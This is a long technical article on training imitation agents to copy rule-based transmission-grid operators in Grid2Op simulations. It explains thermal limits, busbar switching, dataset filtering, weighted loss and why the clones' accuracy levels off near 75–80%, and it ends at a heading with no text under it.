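# Behavioural cloning of expert grid operators: how imitation agents fail on a single wrong action, and how the failures are prevented

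## How a transmission grid is operated, and what it means to clone its operators

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations, wind farms and solar parks to the substations that supply towns and industry. Control room operators watch it around the clock and intervene when part of it nears its limits. Behavioural cloning trains a model to make some of those interventions. The model learns to predict an expert's actions from a record of situations and what the expert did in each. In *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025) trained such models and let them run a small simulated grid. The simplest version carried out every prediction without checking it. It got through most days, but it "occasionally fails by predicting a singular erroneous action". The experts it copied were programs that search a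 simulator rather than people, as in most work on cloning in power grids.

### What operators watch and what they can change

In *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation*, a white paper for newcomers to power systems, Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020) list three constraints that operators must respect at all times. Generation must match consumption, and a mismatch makes the frequency drift from 50 hertz in Europe or 60 in North America. Voltage must stay within about 10% of its nominal value. No line may carry more current than it can withstand. Only the current limit matters for what follows, because the simulators used in this field handle the other two constraints.

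Heat limits how much current a line can carry. A current I through a resistance R produces heat at the rate I²R, so 10% more current means 21% more heat. A hot conductor expands and sags, and if it sags far enough, electricity jumps from it to the ground. Kelly and colleagues name such a flashover as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. Engineers therefore set a thermal limit for each line and monitor its line loading, usually written ρ, which is the current divided by that limit. When ρ is above 1, or 100%, the line is overloaded. It can withstand this for a short time, during which an operator has to find a remedy.

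Operators cannot send power from a chosen generator to a chosen customer, because current divides over all available paths according to their resistance. One way to relieve congestion is to change what enters the network. Redispatch means telling one generator to produce less and another to produce more. Curtailment means telling a generator, typically a wind or solar plant, to cut its output. Both are expensive. De Jong and colleagues cite an estimate by the EU's agency of energy regulators that grid congestion cost Europe about 4 billion euros in 2023.

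The other remedy is a topology action, which means switching a line in or out, or changing how lines, generators and loads connect inside a substation. This needs only the remotely controlled circuit breakers that grids already have. Han, Xu and Hill note in *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) that such breakers often withstand tens of thousands of operations. Kelly and colleagues rank topology actions as the cheapest remedy, followed by redispatch, with cutting off customers last. Both works describe topology actions as under-used.

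### Redirecting flow with two busbars

A simple example, with invented numbers, is a substation with two parallel metal bars, called busbars, and five connections that can each be attached to either bar. Lines A and B bring power in. Lines C and D carry it onwards, and each has a thermal limit of 750 amperes. The fifth connection supplies a small town. Normally all five are attached to bar 1, so they meet at a single point. A and B bring in 650 amperes each, the town takes 100, and the remaining 1,200 divide between C and D. C is the easier path and carries 800 amperes, which gives it a loading (current divided by thermal limit) of 1.07. D carries 400, a loading of 0.53.

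Now the operator moves B and D to bar 2. No current flows between the bars inside the substation, so C carries only the current from A minus what the town draws, which is 550 amperes, a loading of 0.73. D carries the 650 amperes from B, a loading of 0.87. The overload is gone, and no generator has changed its output.

If the operator had moved D and the town to bar 2 instead, power from A and B could have left only through C. C would have had to carry 1,300 amperes, a loading of 1.73, while the town drew its supply backwards through D. Both moves are permissible, and each changes two connections. In a real grid the flows on A and B would also shift, because some power would take other routes, so predicting the outcome requires a power-flow calculation over the whole network and not just a drawing.

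### Cascades and N-1 security

When a line stays overloaded too long, protective equipment disconnects it, or the line fails. Customers still draw the same power, so the flow moves to the remaining lines and may overload another, which then disconnects too. Engineers call this a cascade, and it can black out part or all of a grid.

Operators therefore have to keep the grid within its limits now and also make sure it would stay within them after the loss of any single element, a property called N-1 security. Suppose the same substation has everything on bar 1, with C carrying 700 amperes and D 500. The loadings are 0.93 and 0.67, so both lines are within their limits. If lightning then takes out C, up to 1,200 amperes flow onto D, a loading of 1.6, unless other routes absorb a good part of it. This grid lacked N-1 security. Operators have to provide for such a loss beforehand, since there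 may be little time afterwards. Checking N-1 security also makes a topology action much more laborious to judge, because each candidate requires one calculation per element that might fail.

### From operator to imitation agent

In machine learning terms, the state is a snapshot of the grid. *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (Subramanian, Viebahn and colleagues, 2020) represents the state of a 14-substation grid with 324 numbers: flows, voltages, loadings, the busbar of each element, and how long each line has been overloaded. An action is one thing the operator can do next, such as changing the busbar arrangement at a substation. Doing nothing counts as an action, and most of the time it is the right one. A policy, π, is the rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. An episode is the sequence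 of states and actions from a starting point until the planned end or the loss of the grid.

Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*, divide the grid's state into three parts. The agent cannot affect production and consumption, x, but it can change the topology, τ. Physics then determines the line flows, y = F(x, τ). Each action also affects later states, because a persistent overload disconnects the line and the agent cannot switch the same substation again for a while. If neither were true, each moment would be a separate problem, as in labelling photographs.

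Behavioural cloning nonetheless treats it as a labelling task. Given N recorded pairs of a state sᵢ and the expert's action aᵢ, training looks for the parameters θ of a policy that minimise the average loss

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(π_θ(sᵢ), aᵢ),

where ℓ measures how far the prediction departs from what the expert did. Nothing in this expression refers to what an action does to the grid. A wrong prediction that leaves every line comfortably loaded can cost as much as one that starts a cascade. The expression also penalises sensible alternatives, since it accepts only the recorded action, although Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, point out that several actions may be viable in one situation.

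Reinforcement learning, the more common approach to grid control, needs no expert. The agent tries out actions in a simulator and shifts its policy towards those that earn a higher numerical reward. It can discover behaviour that no expert showed, but de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024) argue in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* that an imitation model is simpler to train and leaves less uncertainty about what it will do.

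### The simulated grids

Almost all the evidence comes from one family of simulations. In 2019 RTE, the French transmission system operator, launched the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions, in which entrants submit programs that must keep a simulated grid running. Since 2020 the competitions have used Grid2Op, an open-source Python package that calculates the power flows and enforces the rules. An agent can use Grid2Op to simulate an action before taking it, much as an operator would run a study first. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) traces the competitions through the 2023 edition.

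Time advances in steps of five minutes. In each step an agent may rearrange one substation, which it then has to leave alone for a cooldown period, 15 minutes in the setup of Subramanian and colleagues. An overloaded line has two steps' grace; if the overload lasts into a third consecutive step, the simulator disconnects the line. In the same setup a current above 150% of the limit disconnects it at once, as would have happened to line C after the second move above, and the line stays out for 50 minutes. An episode ends early, in a "game over", if any of these happens:

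- some demand goes unserved;
- a generator loses its connection;
- a topology action splits the grid into separate islands;
- the power-flow calculation finds no solution.

The smaller of the two standard grids is the IEEE 14-bus system, a textbook network with 14 substations, 20 lines, 11 loads and 5 generators. (A bus is a point where elements meet.) Marot and colleagues chose it for the first competition because it was small enough to analyse but still had alternative paths for power. The textbook version has no thermal limits, so the organisers set their own, chosen so that overloads appeared about 3% of the time if nobody intervened and most could be resolved. Subramanian and colleagues later changed some of these limits, and both studies by de Jong and colleagues use the changed values. The grid's difficulty therefore depends partly on design decisions, and a success rate on it is little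 evidence of performance on any real network. Researchers still use it to compare designs before moving to larger scales. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, call it a sandbox for this purpose, and their best agent, which searches ahead through possible action sequences, survived 98.43% of the time steps.

Episode length matters as much as the limits do. The data consist of about a thousand 28-day scenarios. De Jong and colleagues cut these into single days of 288 steps and restored the default topology every midnight. An agent that never acted completed 59.8% of those days. Zetto and colleagues ran the 28 days without a break, and such an agent lasted 847 of 8,064 steps on average, or about three days. Percentages from the two kinds of run are not comparable.

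The larger grid is the IEEE 118-bus system. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes its use in the competition of late 2020, where episodes lasted a week and agents had more than 70,000 discrete actions available. One of that year's two tracks used the full network, and the other used an excerpt of 36 substations. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) lists 59 lines, 37 loads and 22 generators for 2020, which are evidently the counts for the excerpt.

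Grid2Op's basic rules do not require N-1 security, so an agent that ignores it suffers no penalty until a line fails. Experimenters therefore add the failures themselves. de Jong and colleagues distinguish a full-network regime without outages, a planned-outage regime in which one line is out for the whole day, and an unplanned-outage regime. In the unplanned-outage regime, a simulated opponent disables a randomly chosen line for four hours, twice a day, with at least an hour between outages. The share of days the do-nothing agent completes falls to 46.6%. This regime is milder than it sounds because the opponent draws from only six lines. The researchers had picked these lines for their training data because a rule-based expert could run the grid well without them. In the 2020 competition, the opponent targeted the most heavily loaded lines instead.

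### Why anyone wants a fast imitator

Topology actions are cheap, but operators make little use of them, mainly because there are so many. With two interchangeable busbars, n elements allow 2ⁿ⁻¹ arrangements. Subramanian and colleagues rule out those that leave a single element alone on a bar, or a bar with no line attached. For the five-element substation described above, this leaves 16 − 5 = 11. Across the 14-bus grid they count 112 arrangements, which is the number of choices at any one step. Zetto and colleagues, with looser rules, start from 405 actions and keep 203 after removing mirror images. But the arrangements of different substations multiply, so the grid as a whole has over 23 million topologies, and real transmission networks, with thousands of nodes, have far more.

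On the 14-bus grid, de Jong and colleagues measured 0.68 seconds per decision for an expert program that simulates every available action one step ahead, and 4.7 seconds for one that also simulates the loss of individual lines. Their cloned neural network needed 0.0006 seconds, roughly 1,200 times faster than the first program and 8,200 times faster than the second. The gain has no practical value on a grid this small, since even 4.7 seconds fits easily into a five-minute step. The case for cloning is that simulating every action takes longer as grids grow.

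TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, where two of the three researchers work, has built a tool called GridOptions that searches for useful topologies using fast power-flow calculations. According to de Jong and colleagues, GridOptions has shown that even simple topological strategies could cut line congestion by 10 to 20%. The tool covers eight substations, and it is slow enough that it can only be used to plan a day ahead. Its developers propose using machine learning to overcome both limits. Cloning suits that purpose because the slow search is run once, to make the training data. The model that later runs the grid only has to reproduce the search's results.

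## Choosing whose decisions to copy and recording them

A clone copies the expert's blind spots along with its skill, so the choice of expert, whether human or program, matters a lot. Human operators know their own grid, including equipment problems that no simulator models, and grid companies have years of control-room archives. A program that searches a simulator is limited to what the simulator models, but it can supply millions of decisions and store a rating of every alternative with each one.

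### Finding operators' decisions in a grid archive

Donnot, Guyon and colleagues (2017), in *Introducing machine learning for power system operation support*, set out to imitate the dispatchers, or control room operators, of the French transmission grid. RTE, the grid's operator, archives a snapshot of the grid every five minutes. The researchers had about 485,000 snapshots from November 2011 to August 2016, each covering more than 11,000 lines, about 7,000 loads and 3,000 generating units. They expected dispatchers to accept suggestions more readily if the suggestions resembled what dispatchers had done before, and they hoped to make one dispatcher's good solutions available to the others. They also noted that people consider things a mathematical formulation leaves out. For example, a dispatcher may avoid a circuit breaker they know is in bad shape.

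The trouble is that the archive shows what the grid looked like and not what anyone decided. If a substation's busbar arrangement differs between two snapshots, a dispatcher may have been relieving an overload, preparing for maintenance, or carrying out a periodic test of whether a breaker still opens. RTE had no central record of the reasons. Donnot and colleagues therefore worked out the purpose of each change by calculating what would have happened without it:

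1. Take a snapshot at time t and another at a later time t + h. Combine the topology of the first with the production and consumption of the second, and recalculate the flows.
2. If a line in this hypothetical grid exceeds its limit, some topology change between the two times may have prevented an overload.
3. Apply the changes from that interval to the hypothetical grid, one at a time. Any single change that removes the overload counts as a remedial action.

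They ran this on the first six months of 2012, with intervals from five minutes to 24 hours. Of 1,163,940 hypothetical grids, 81,476 (7%) had a line above 95% of its thermal limit, their criterion for an unsafe grid. In 17,587 of these, a single change from the archive would have fixed the problem. Many of these changes are repeats, because the same change appears in every pair of snapshots with one taken before it and one after. There were 3,266 different remedial actions, and even this figure counts the same switch twice if it relieved two different lines. Overloads appeared on 2,008 lines, about 18% of the network, and the method found a remedy for 964 of them.

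The method still doesn't provide everything a clone would need. It applies the 95% criterion only with all remaining lines in service and doesn't check N-1 security, which would have taken about 10,000 times as much computation. It can therefore overlook an action that a dispatcher took to prepare for the loss of a line. It also counts a maintenance switch as a remedy if the switch happened to keep a line below 95%. Finally, it pairs each action with the hypothetical overloaded grid, which the dispatcher never saw because he or she had acted in time.

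A series of snapshots also doesn't show which options a dispatcher studied and rejected, or when they looked at a heavily loaded grid and rightly left it alone. Snapshots record only part of what dispatchers know about the bad breaker. A model could learn from the archive that dispatchers rarely use the breaker, but if nothing in the snapshot describes its condition, the model would keep avoiding it after the repair.

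Donnot and colleagues published their method before they had trained a clone. They had trained neural networks that approximate power-flow calculations on two small test grids, with errors of roughly 1 to 2% in the line flows. They planned for a second network to identify the substation where a topology action was worth looking for, and for conventional simulators to check each proposal before a dispatcher saw it.

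As of 2026, published clones of human transmission operators are hard to find, and the imitation agents in van der Sar and colleagues' survey all learn from programs. Grid companies may have built clones of their operators without publishing the work, but there is no good evidence yet on how well such a clone would run a grid.

### Two programs that search a simulator

The experts that de Jong and colleagues cloned are two short programs for the 14-bus grid. Their greedy agent does the following at each five-minute step:

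1. Read the highest line loading in the grid. If it is below 0.97, do nothing.
2. Otherwise, simulate every available action and note the highest line loading that each would leave.
3. Carry out the action with the lowest result.

The value 0.97 is the activity threshold. Without it the agent would rearrange substations all day for tiny improvements.

The N-1 agent has the same first step but chooses its action differently:

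1. If the highest line loading is below 0.97, do nothing.
2. Otherwise, simulate every action and keep those that leave all lines below 1.
3. For each of these, simulate the loss of each line on a fixed list, one line at a time, and note the worst loading that results.
4. Carry out the action whose worst loading is lowest. If no action passed step 2, or if each of them ends in a game over for some line loss, choose as the greedy agent would.

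With invented numbers, suppose that the highest loading is now 1.04 and there are four options.

| Option | Highest loading afterwards | Worst loading after losing a line |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.04 | 1.60 |
| Action P | 0.82 | 1.35 |
| Action Q | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| Action R | 1.02 | 1.05 |

The greedy agent picks P, which gives the most immediate relief. The N-1 agent rules out R and doing nothing, because both leave a line overloaded, and then chooses Q over P. Q leaves a loading of 0.98, which is still above the threshold, so the N-1 agent repeats the procedure five minutes later.

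This agent provides less than N-1 security as operators understand it. Its list omits the lines whose loss makes this small grid almost impossible to run. It minimises the worst-case loading but doesn't require it to be below 1, so it accepts Q even though losing a line would then cause an overload. It also considers line losses only once the activity threshold is reached. In the earlier substation example, where C had a loading of 0.93 and its loss would have pushed D to 1.6, the N-1 agent would have done nothing. A clone trained on this agent's decisions has no examples of stricter security to learn from.

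### How well the experts do themselves

de Jong and colleagues ran both programs on all their scenarios without outages, close to 28,000 days. The greedy agent completed 99.73% of them, which means it lost the grid on about 75 days. The N-1 agent completed 100%. It was also much busier, with 51,716 actions against 25,843, or nearly two a day instead of one. Another action followed directly on 36.4% of its actions, compared with 7.5% for the greedy agent. The researchers attribute this to choices like Q in the example, which trade immediate relief for robustness and leave the agent active. The choice of expert therefore changes what the record looks like as well as its quality: the N-1 agent supplies many more examples of actions that belong to a sequence.

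With random outages, the greedy agent completed 81.79% of days and the N-1 agent 92.39%. The second figure is for the two agents combined, because the researchers had designed the N-1 agent for an intact grid and let the greedy agent take over whenever a line was out. Since both experts handled outages in the same way, the difference of more than ten percentage points must come from the periods between outages, when the N-1 agent arranged the grid to better withstand the next line loss.

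The greedy agent's results depended heavily on which line was out for the whole day. It completed 99.70% of days without line 2 and 94.77% without line 6, but it failed almost every day when any one of most of the low-voltage lines was out. With one of those lines out, neither of these two agents is a competent expert to copy.

### A program that dispatches generators

Rule-based experts can control generators as well as topology. In *Real-time power system dispatch scheme using grid expert strategy-based imitation learning*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) cloned a program that adjusts generators every five minutes. The "grid expert" of the title is a set of formulas, not a human dispatcher. When a line is at risk of overloading, the program looks for generators within two connections of it, then lowers the output of those upstream and raises the output of those downstream in steps of 5% of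 their maximum. Other rules even out line loading, match production to forecast demand, and start or stop generators if adjusting the running ones is not enough. Because the program calculates these actions directly instead of searching for an optimum, it can label large amounts of data.

The test grid was a version of the 118-bus system in which wind and solar plants replaced 19 of the 54 generators. Xu and colleagues first trained a neural network on recorded decisions of the program. They then let the network run the simulated grid while the program labelled the situations the network reached. This second stage converged after about 4,000 simulated days of 288 steps each and used more than a million labels, which no dispatcher could have supplied. The average reward, a score that combines line loading, use of renewable power and generating cost, rose from 1.6 after plain cloning to 1.72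 after the second stage. A reinforcement learning agent reached 1.32 after 46.5 hours of training, while the second stage of the clone took 3.2 hours.

The researchers then chose ten days and gave each a different disturbance, such as a disconnected line or a sudden 15% drop in renewable output. The clone kept the grid running on all ten, a conventional dispatch method on eight and the reinforcement learning agent on seven. In a separate trial, they disconnected one line at 08:20. Under the clone, a second line became overloaded at 09:15, and changes of 5 to 7 megawatts at three generators cleared the overload within five minutes. Under both other methods, the disturbance led to cascading failures and a blackout.

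The test covered only ten days and did not compare the clone with the formula-based program it had copied, which would have been the most informative comparison. If the formulas alone would also have survived those days, the clone can add only speed. The clone needed 0.13 seconds per decision and the conventional method 2.2, but Xu and colleagues give no time for the formulas, which they had designed to be fast.

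### Copying as preparation for reinforcement learning

Most grid agents that start by copying an expert do not stop there. van der Sar and colleagues count eight agents out of twenty-two that use imitation, five of them as a starting point for reinforcement learning and three as the main method. (Their overview table is longer than the count in their text, with 26 agents and nine marked for imitation. The ninth, which shared first place in the 2019 competition, also used it for pre-training.)

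Pre-training is used because reinforcement learning on a power grid often produces agents that never act. De Jong and colleagues explain in their later study that this happens because doing nothing is usually right. A cloned agent at least starts out tending to act when a line is close to its limit.

Several later agents followed the four-stage design of a Huawei entry that came second in one track of the 2020 competition. The first stage, the Teacher, searches the whole action space greedily to find which actions are ever worth taking, and keeps 208 out of more than 66,000. The Tutor runs the grid greedily with those 208. The Junior is a neural network that learns to predict the Tutor's choices, and the Senior starts from the Junior's weights and continues with reinforcement learning. A 2023 successor replaced the greedy search in the first two stages with a search that simulates line losses.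 This enlarged the list to 508 actions, and the competition score rose from 46.89 to 49.12. The successor also added a rule for returning to the default topology, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to the better expert.

Good results from such agents are weak evidence of how well cloning works on its own, because the Senior can unlearn the Junior's mistakes by making them in a simulator before it is evaluated. An agent trained only by imitation still has its mistakes when it is deployed. Shortening the list of actions has a lasting effect on both kinds of agent, because the demonstrations cannot include actions that the Teacher discards.

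### What each recorded example contains

de Jong and colleagues built their dataset from both of their experts. The N-1 agent supplied decisions on the intact grid. The greedy agent supplied decisions on six variants of it, each missing, for the whole day, one of the six lines that the random-outage tests disable. The result was 196,477 training examples, plus 26,228 for tuning the model and 59,150 for testing it. All days from the same 28-day scenario went into the same part, so the test does not reward a model for remembering a month it has already seen.

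Each example consists of a state and an action. The state includes the active power, reactive power and voltage of every generator and load. It includes the same three quantities for both ends of every line, as well as the current, thermal limit and loading. It also includes the busbar each element is attached to. The action is a list of zeros and ones that marks which elements change busbar.

The experts' simulations used forecasts of production and consumption for the next step, which the examples omit. Two nearly identical states can therefore be paired with different actions, and the researchers suspect that this limits how accurately any model can predict those actions. The bad breaker posed the same problem, but here the missing information exists in digital form, so future experimenters could add it.

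The dataset could also record more about each decision. Both experts calculate a result for every action but keep only the best one. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* describes a clone trained on scores for all viable actions, which did better than clones trained on single choices and better than the expert itself. An archive of operators' work doesn't contain these scores. Someone could calculate them afterwards in a simulator, but they wouldn't show how the operator judged the alternatives.

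### What the researchers removed

Nearly 28,000 days on each of seven versions of the grid, at 288 steps a day, make about 56 million steps. The dataset contains some 282,000 of them, or one in 200. De Jong and colleagues left out the steps at which an expert did nothing because the loading was below 0.97, and every day on which the expert failed to keep the grid running.

If the automatic do-nothing steps were left in, a model trained on all 56 million steps could be right more than 99% of the time by never acting. The examples left after removing them come from moments when the expert had to search for an action, and a few common actions still dominate. The researchers kept the cases in which an expert searched above the threshold and concluded that no change was best. These deliberate decisions not to act, which the French archive cannot show, teach the model that a high loading does not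 always call for a switch.

The drawback is that the model learns nothing about a calm grid. It has no examples of leaving a good arrangement alone after a successful action has brought the loading back to, say, 0.85. The imitation agent therefore needs a fixed rule that runs the model only when loading is above the same threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 to act earlier would mean using the model in situations absent from its training data.

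Removing failed days keeps the agent from copying decisions that led to a blackout, but it also discards the other decisions made on those days, most of which may have been sound. The researchers split the 28-day scenarios into single days partly to limit this loss. If a blackout occurs on the twentieth day of an unbroken run, the rule also discards the nineteen good days before it, whereas with separate days it discards only the twentieth.

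On the intact grid the rule removes no data, because the N-1 agent never failed there. With line 6 out, the greedy agent failed on about one day in nineteen, presumably the hardest days. Those days may include attempts that brought a badly overloaded grid back under control for an hour or two before something else went wrong. The rule discards any such partial recoveries and keeps only those that lasted.

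The dataset contains no sudden outages, and so no recoveries from them, because the greedy agent handled such outages too poorly and the N-1 agent would have taken too long to run. In the variants with a missing line, the line is already out at midnight, when every substation is in its default arrangement. The training data therefore has no examples of a line failing in the afternoon while two or three substations are in some other arrangement, but the random-outage tests put the model in that situation.

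Recordings of an expert's own operation also hardly ever show what to do after a mistake that only a clone would make. Each expert simulates an action before taking it, so it rarely reaches a state like the one after the second move in the substation example, with 1,300 amperes on a line built for 750. Either program could choose an action for that state if given it as input.

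## Training the imitation agent and reading its accuracy

The 14-bus grid has 56 objects (generators, loads and line ends), each of which can connect to either of two busbars. De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Generalizable Graph Neural Networks for Robust Power Grid Topology Control*, trained models that output one number between 0 and 1 for each object. A number near 1 means that the object should move to the other busbar, and a number near 0 means that it should stay. On larger grids, this design needs far fewer outputs than one with an output for each possible action, because the number of actions grows much faster than the number of objects. However, the model can produce combinations of outputs that don't match any permissible action.

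The simplest model is a fully connected network, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. It receives the whole state as a list of 344 numbers. The list contains three measurements for each generator or load, six for each line end, and 56 entries that give the busbar of each object. When a line is out of service, its measurements become zeros and its busbar entries become −1. The list passes through four hidden layers of 230 units each to the 56 outputs.

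### Why the loss needed weights

Training adjusts the network to minimise

L = mean of −wᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)],

where pᵢ is the output for object i, yᵢ is 1 if the expert moved that object and 0 if it did not, and wᵢ is a weight. With all weights at 1, this is the usual cross-entropy loss for yes-or-no predictions. It is small when the output is close to the right answer and grows steeply when the model is confident and wrong.

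De Jong and colleagues (2024) added the weights because their models tended to predict zero for every object. An action moves only a few objects, so nearly all the yᵢ are zero. If an action moves two objects, a model that predicts all zeros is still right about the other 54. The researchers gave full weight to the objects at the substation where the expert acted and at the substation where the model proposed to act. All other objects got a weight of 0.1.

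Suppose the expert acts at a substation with five objects and the model picks the same substation. If all 56 objects count equally, those five make up 5/56 of the total weight, or 9%. If the other 51 are weighted at 0.1, the five make up 5/(5 + 51 × 0.1), or about half. If the model picks the wrong substation, the objects there also count in full, so errors there are not discounted. The researchers chose 0.1 after trying several values, but did not include this setting in their systematic search.

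### From an output to an action

The agent selects the permissible action nearest to its outputs. If no output exceeds 0.5, the prediction counts as doing nothing.

Take the substation from the earlier example, with lines A and B bringing power in, C and D carrying it onwards, a small town, and everything on bar 1. Suppose that the outputs are 0.10 for A, 0.45 for B, 0.15 for C, 0.90 for D and 0.40 for the town, and that the outputs everywhere else in the grid are close to zero. Rounding would move only D, which would leave D alone on bar 2, and the list of permissible actions excludes that. The agent has to find the closest action on the list. The studies don't specify the measure of distance, so this example uses the sum of the absolute differences:

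| Action | A | B | C | D | Town | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.40 | |
| Move B and D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Move D and the town | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.40 |
| Move B, D and the town | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

The agent moves B and D, the move that cleared the overload. If the output for B were lowered to 0.40 and the town's raised to 0.45, the nearest action would instead be to move D and the town, which pushes line C to 173% of its limit. Yet if the expert had moved B and D, the unweighted loss summed over these five objects would rise only from 1.68 to 1.89. The rise is small because the loss compares the outputs with the expert's choice one object at a time.

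De Jong and colleagues apply the replacement step when they validate, test or use a model, but not during training. The step raised the fully connected network's test accuracy from 73.9% to 76.6%. Evidently, many outputs were close to the expert's action but did not match any action on the list.

### How often the models agree with the expert

Accuracy is the share of test examples in which the model's final action matches the expert's. De Jong and colleagues trained five copies of each type of model from different random starting weights and averaged the results. They compared the fully connected network with two graph neural networks, which use the grid's connections in their calculations.

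| Test accuracy (%) | Fully connected | Homogeneous graph | Heterogeneous graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test examples | 76.6 | 73.0 | 78.5 |
| Default topology | 94.5 | 94.2 | 95.3 |
| Split substations | 61.3 | 54.8 | 64.1 |
| Unseen outages | 34.7 | 61.1 | 65.1 |

The fully connected network's action differs from the expert's in almost one case out of four. Its accuracy is only slightly higher on the examples it trained on, at 79.2%, so memorising the training data explains only a small part of the error.

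The overall figure combines two kinds of situation in which the network's accuracy differs widely. In 46% of the test examples, the grid is still in its default topology, with everything at each substation on one busbar, and the network agrees with the expert 94.5% of the time. In the rest, at least one substation is already split between its two busbars, and agreement falls to 61.3%. Each simulated day begins in the default topology, so the model's first decision of the day is usually an easy one. Once the agent has split a substation, it next faces a decision on which models of this kind disagree with the expert about four times in ten.

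The unseen outages test how well the models perform on grids that differ from those in the training data. The test cases are the greedy agent's decisions with line 1 or line 3 out, and neither outage occurs in the main dataset. The fully connected network matched the expert in only 34.7% of these cases. An outage appears in this network's input as zeros and −1s at particular positions, and the training data never had them at those positions. In a graph network, an outage removes a connection, but the rules for combining information from the remaining neighbours stay the same. The heterogeneous graph network reached 65.1%. Networks of the same type trained on these two outages reached 80.7%, so most of the gap comes from the missing training data and not from the two grids being harder.

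### Two ways to draw the same grid

A graph network keeps a list of numbers for each object. Each layer updates an object's list by combining it with its neighbours' lists. De Jong and colleagues used eight layers, so information could travel eight connections. The result depends on which objects count as neighbours.

Most earlier work on these grids connects two objects in the graph if they are on the same busbar or are the two ends of one line. De Jong and colleagues call this the homogeneous graph because it does not distinguish between kinds of connection. It works as long as each substation uses one busbar. When a substation is split, the objects on bar 1 and bar 2 are no longer neighbours, although the model has to decide whether to move objects between them. An object on bar 1 then gets no direct information about the objects it would join on bar 2, even though they are at the same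 substation.

The heterogeneous graph adds connections between objects on different busbars of the same substation. Its network uses separate weights for the three kinds of neighbour (same busbar, other busbar, other end of the line), so it can distinguish current connections from potential ones. The accuracies fit this explanation well. The two graph networks differ by about one percentage point in the default topology and by more than nine when substations are split.

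The ranking may not hold for other designs. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer, 2026) compares ten graphs by training agents with reinforcement learning on the 14-bus grid, keeping everything else the same. Agents completed 93.3% of the test episodes with the heterogeneous graph, 96.2% with the homogeneous one, and 96.7% with a much coarser graph that has one node for each busbar in use.

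One likely reason is that the two studies turn the graph into an action differently. De Jong and colleagues use graph layers up to the output, so each object's decision depends on the information that reaches it through the graph's connections. Degenkolb and colleagues average the information from all nodes and pass the result to an ordinary fully connected network, which can relate the two busbars without a direct connection between them. De Jong and colleagues had suggested that such added layers explain why homogeneous graphs did well in earlier work. There is still good reason to prefer the heterogeneous graph for a clone with one output per object, but it is not a better description of a power grid for every purpose.

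### Rare actions and overlapping ones

Three quite different networks levelled off at around 75 to 80% accuracy, which suggests a difficulty in the data. De Jong and colleagues attributed this to two causes.

Some actions are rare, and the models predict them even less often than the expert took them. This is a normal result of training to minimise average error, because when a model can't tell two actions apart, predicting the more common one gives a lower average error. Rarity does not fully explain the errors, however. In the 2024 study by de Jong and colleagues, accuracy differed widely between actions with similar frequencies. The model got the fourth most common action right 82.3% of the time and the fifth most common only 61.1%, though neither lacked examples.

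The other cause is class overlap, which means that the expert takes different actions in very similar situations. The researchers took the pairs of actions that the models confused most often and plotted the situations in which the expert had chosen each action. The two groups of situations partly overlapped, and the errors were in the overlap.

A nearest-neighbour test matched each of 2,500 validation examples with the most similar other situation and checked whether the expert had acted the same way in both. The model's accuracy was 92.97% when the expert's actions matched and 44.44% when they differed. The fully connected network scored 78.6% on the validation data. If the 2,500 examples are typical of that data, about 30% of situations have a nearest neighbour with a different action, and these situations produce roughly three quarters of all errors.

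The 2024 study attributes the two percentages from this test to a fully connected network, but the 2025 study attributes the same percentages to a heterogeneous graph network. Two different models are very unlikely to agree to the second decimal, so one of the attributions is probably a mistake, although the 2025 study does mention similar trends across models.

The test is also weaker evidence for overlap than the size of the gap suggests. Any model makes more errors near the border between two classes, even if the classes do not overlap. Rare actions have few neighbours of the same class, so rarity may explain some of the errors in the 44.44% group.

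The researchers suspect that the overlap arises because the recorded examples lack forecasts. The 2024 study proposed adding forecasts to the inputs, but the 2025 study reused the same dataset, so the hypothesis remained untested. It would be easy to check, because a sharp rise in accuracy with the forecasts included would show that the missing information was the cause.

Near-ties between actions are a second possible source of error. If one action leaves the highest loading at 0.820 and another at 0.821, a tiny change in demand can reverse their order and change the expert's choice. Forecasts would make the choice predictable in principle, but the model would have to estimate loadings to a tenth of a percentage point, for no practical benefit.

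The use of two experts is a less likely cause. Only the greedy agent's examples have a line out, so the state indicates which expert the model should copy.

### When several actions would do

When a dataset has only one label per situation, accuracy counts an equally good alternative as an error. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent has to get from the top left corner of a 20 by 20 board to the bottom right. Every route that goes only right and down takes 38 steps, the minimum, so an expert that chooses between right and down at random is optimal. A clone that goes right until it reaches the edge and then down is also optimal, but if the expert chooses each direction with equal probability, the two agree on only about half the moves where there is a choice. The paper notes that accuracy "is not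 a good metric" for such an expert.

The programs that de Jong and colleagues cloned don't choose at random, but a model without the forecasts may be unable to predict which of several similar actions they will choose. This affects its accuracy in the same way that random choices would.

One remedy is to record more than one acceptable action for each situation. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes two ways to get them. Researchers can ask the expert about the same situation several times, or use an expert that returns several solutions at once. In one example it cites, an optimisation program ran for an hour per problem to collect up to a thousand solutions within 10% of the best. Collecting them from a greedy grid expert takes much less computing time, since researchers need only keep its simulation results.

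### Turning simulation results into soft labels

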